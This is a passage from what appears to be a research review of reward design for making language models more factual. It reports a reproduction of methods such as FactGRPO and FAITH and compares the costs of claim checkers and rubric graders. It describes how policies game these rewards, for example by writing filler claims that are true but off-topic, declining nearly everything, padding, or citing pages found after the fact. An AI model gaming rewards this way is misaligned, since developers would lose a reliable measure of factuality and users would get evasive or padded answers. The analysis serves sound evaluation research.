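| None (original model) | 41.6 | 35.1 | 32.5 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 42.4 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 43.5 | 34.3 | 32.6 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 40.3 | 28.1 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| FactGRPO | 23.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 17.0 | 37.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |

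No method gave a substantial gain. FactGRPO's 1.7-point lead on biographies is statistically significant, but not if a full answer must contain 23 supported claims instead of 20. FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because its answers contain very few claims.

The results on SimpleQA's short questions are more worrying. FactGRPO is meant to improve factuality, but it more than tripled the number of wrong answers, from 154 to 534, while right answers rose only from 34 to 52. The share of questions the model declined fell from 81% to 41%.

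The reward did not cause this. Amatya and colleagues also tested each model after its imitation stage, before it had received any reward, and the FactGRPO model already behaved this way. For the four methods with a separate imitation stage, the training that followed made no significant difference on any of the four tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these methods don't help at this scale, but weaker evidence about the rewards, which had little effect of any kind. The rewards might have more effect with longer training, larger models or updates to all the weights. Each result also comes from a single run.

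### Credit without the goal

Amatya and colleagues found filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. The model's answer about a garden designer named Diego Suarez contained a disclaimer that it had no information about him, a description of what garden designers do, and the names of three famous ones. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on the factual part of the reward. An answer about a humorist called Shaolin described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. Both answers come from an earlier run without the relevance bonus, but the bonus adds at most 0.1, so an answer that doesn't earn it can still score well.

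These cases show that the reward gives credit for filler, but not that training taught the model to write it. Among the methods that produced long answers, about 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, with FactGRPO at the bottom of that range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision on biographies by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the original model. On Alpaca-Fact, however, FactGRPO lost more, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. Chen and colleagues' own full-length experiments are better evidence that the policy learns to exploit this gap.

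FAITH's biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to 3. This happened while the model was learning to imitate its training examples, which were short reference answers to quiz-like questions. The reward applied afterward did not reverse the shrinkage. It accepts any answer that the reference contains, so a fragment can earn full credit.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every model's answers with every method's reward, and the five rewards agreed less than they should if they are meant to measure the same quality. FLAME's reward gave the original model's answers higher scores than the FLAME model's. FactGRPO's reward gave its own model's answers the highest scores only because all the others failed its format check.

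### The score is also a proxy

A disappointing result could mean that the models didn't improve or that the tests failed to detect an improvement. Amatya and colleagues examined the second possibility by scoring the same answers in a different way.

| Change to the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 15 points for models that write long answers |
| Check biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
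| Expect 29 supported claims in a full biography instead of 5 | The original model's combined score falls from 44.2% to 33.1% |
| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them 0 | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Use a different grader for short answers | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA verdicts change |

By comparison, no method that wrote long biographies changed their precision by more than 7 points. The choice of evidence therefore matters more than the choice of method. It can also change the ranking, since FactGRPO moves from slightly below the original model to significantly above it when Wikipedia is the evidence.

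Papers also define recall in different ways. Luo and colleagues base the expected number of claims on the models being compared, so adding a model that makes many claims lowers the other models' scores. *VeriFastScore* counts unsupported claims toward recall, although these claims still lower precision. Results for the same model can also differ considerably between papers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a biography precision of 25.9% in Chen and colleagues' tests and 35.8% in the reproduction. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within one experiment.

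To test the claim checker, two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 203 (78%) of the claims that both had labelled for support, and the checker matched their verdict on 84% of those 203. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so it probably understates precision. Only 55% of the claims the relevance filter removed were irrelevant, so the losses of 4 to 15 points are upper limits.

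*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that VeriScore accepted 50% of the unsupported claims in a separate set labelled by people, whereas the audit's figures imply a rate below 10%. Four other checkers accepted between 36% and 66%. The two tests used different claims, and the people in the audit judged each claim only from the evidence they were shown, so a misleading search result could have misled both them and the checker. A developer can't assume that either error rate will hold for a new policy.

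### What it costs to check a claim

The computing power needed for claim checking may help explain why the reproduction stopped at a tenth of FactGRPO's training. Chen and colleagues used 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors to train the model and write the drafts, and another 32 to run the claim checker. Amatya and colleagues' first run used two processors in total.

The original VeriScore program works through an answer one piece at a time. *VeriFastScore* reports that a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims needs 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches, and 23 calls to judge the results. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds. Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by making the calls at the same time on many copies of the model, though the number of calls stayed the same.

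A training run like theirs, with about 4,000 prompts and four drafts for each, requires checking 16,000 drafts. At 23 claims per draft, that takes 368,000 searches and as many verdicts. *FIRE* (2024) reports a price of about a tenth of a cent per search, so the searches would cost roughly $390, but most of the expense is in the processors.

Checking by hand would cost far more. At the 2023 estimate of $4 per biography, 16,000 drafts would cost $64,000. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), annotators earned $1 for each answer with citations, which took them about four minutes. At that rate, the drafts would cost $16,000 and take more than 1,000 hours. Counting the words or citation marks in the same drafts would cost practically nothing, which is much of the appeal of cheap proxies.

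Newer checkers reduce the work needed. *VeriFastScore* searches once per sentence, then extracts and judges all the claims in a single call. It reports a 6.6-fold speedup over VeriScore, but its average times, 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for VeriFastScore, imply about 4.5. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 for ranking models and 0.80 for single answers, which a reward has to rank. Its developers consider it still too slow for training that needs quick feedback.

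Zheng and colleagues trained a checker that groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low. It used about 3 searches per answer, compared with 16 to 107 for the earlier tools, and was slightly more accurate than the best of them. But it misjudged 15% of the claims it checked without a search. A policy trained with this checker as its reward might drift toward falsehoods that sound familiar.

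A more expensive model doesn't always check better. In the *FIRE* tests, which used models from 2024, the model calls for one set of fact-checks cost $0.19 with GPT-4o mini and $146 with o1-preview. On false claims, GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 and o1-preview scored 0.69 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

### What it costs to grade against a rubric

Rubric grading is cheap for short answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), grading 6,400 drafts over a 100-step run cost $18.42 with GPT-4o, or about 0.3 cents per draft. A pair of cheaper graders cost $4.46 and produced a better model. In *Autorubric* (2026), 50 steps cost about $12.

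Writing the rubrics can cost more than applying them. *RULER* (2026) paid an average of 6.6 cents per prompt to have Claude Opus 4.6 write criteria, or $2,013 for 30,737 prompts. Grading eight drafts with GPT-4o at the rate above would cost about 2.3 cents. The *RULER* prompts were for drawings, so the 6.6-cent average is only a rough guide for reports, and criteria based on searches would cost more. However, a developer pays for the rubrics once and can reuse them in later runs.

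Research agents are much more expensive to grade because the grader may have to read the whole record of a run. Suppose the record is 30,000 tokens long and the rubric has seven criteria. *DeepFact* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens. At that price, sending the record once for each criterion costs 42 cents, compared with 6 cents for sending it once for all seven. With eight drafts per prompt and thousands of prompts, the difference comes to thousands of dollars.

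*RubricEM* (2026) describes a training run that used 10,368 H100-hours over 20 days and made 288 grader calls for each batch of 32 questions. If each of its 1,432 steps used one batch, the run made about 412,000 calls. After a week, the researchers cut the run from 32 H100 processors to 16 because the outside grading service could not keep up. Scoring several stages in one call cut their estimated grading bill by 60% to 70%.

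StepFun found a large grader too expensive and slow, so it trained a smaller one to imitate it. It also found that agreement with human experts depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the strength of the grader. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes a similar case in its title. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that two graders with similar agreement with experts had very different effects on the policy, so agreement on ordinary reports is a weak guide to what happens in training. A strong grader may therefore be worth its extra cost.

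### The designs compared

The table sets the cheap proxies beside the designs from the earlier sections. The prices are for short answers unless it says otherwise.

| What earns the reward | What the developer needs | Cost of checking | Known way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, headings or number of citations | A counting program | Practically nothing | Padding, empty headings, citations that support nothing |
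| Verified facts | A claim checker and a source of evidence | About 60 calls and searches per answer with VeriScore | True claims that don't answer the question |
| Right answers, with credit for declining | Questions with known answers | One comparison per answer | Declining nearly everything |
| Proof of sourcing | The record of the run and a grader | A lookup per citation and at least one verdict per claim | Answering from memory and finding a page afterwards |
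| Completed stages | A way to score unfinished work | Practically nothing for a count of searches; a grader call per step for quality | Pointless searches and empty steps |
| Criteria in a rubric | A rubric for each prompt and a grader | Under a cent per draft, plus several cents to write each rubric; far more for research agents | Adding whatever the rubric lists, at the expense of accuracy and brevity |
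| Passing a gate | A reliable test for one condition | The cost of that test | Short or uninformative drafts that contain nothing to fail |

Independent checks outside the reward can cost more per text because they don't have to cover every draft. A sample of 300 is enough to expose all but the rarest tricks, and having people check that many short biographies would cost $1,200 at $4 each. For research reports with ten times as many claims, a sample of the same size might cost $12,000, still far less than having people check every draft in training.
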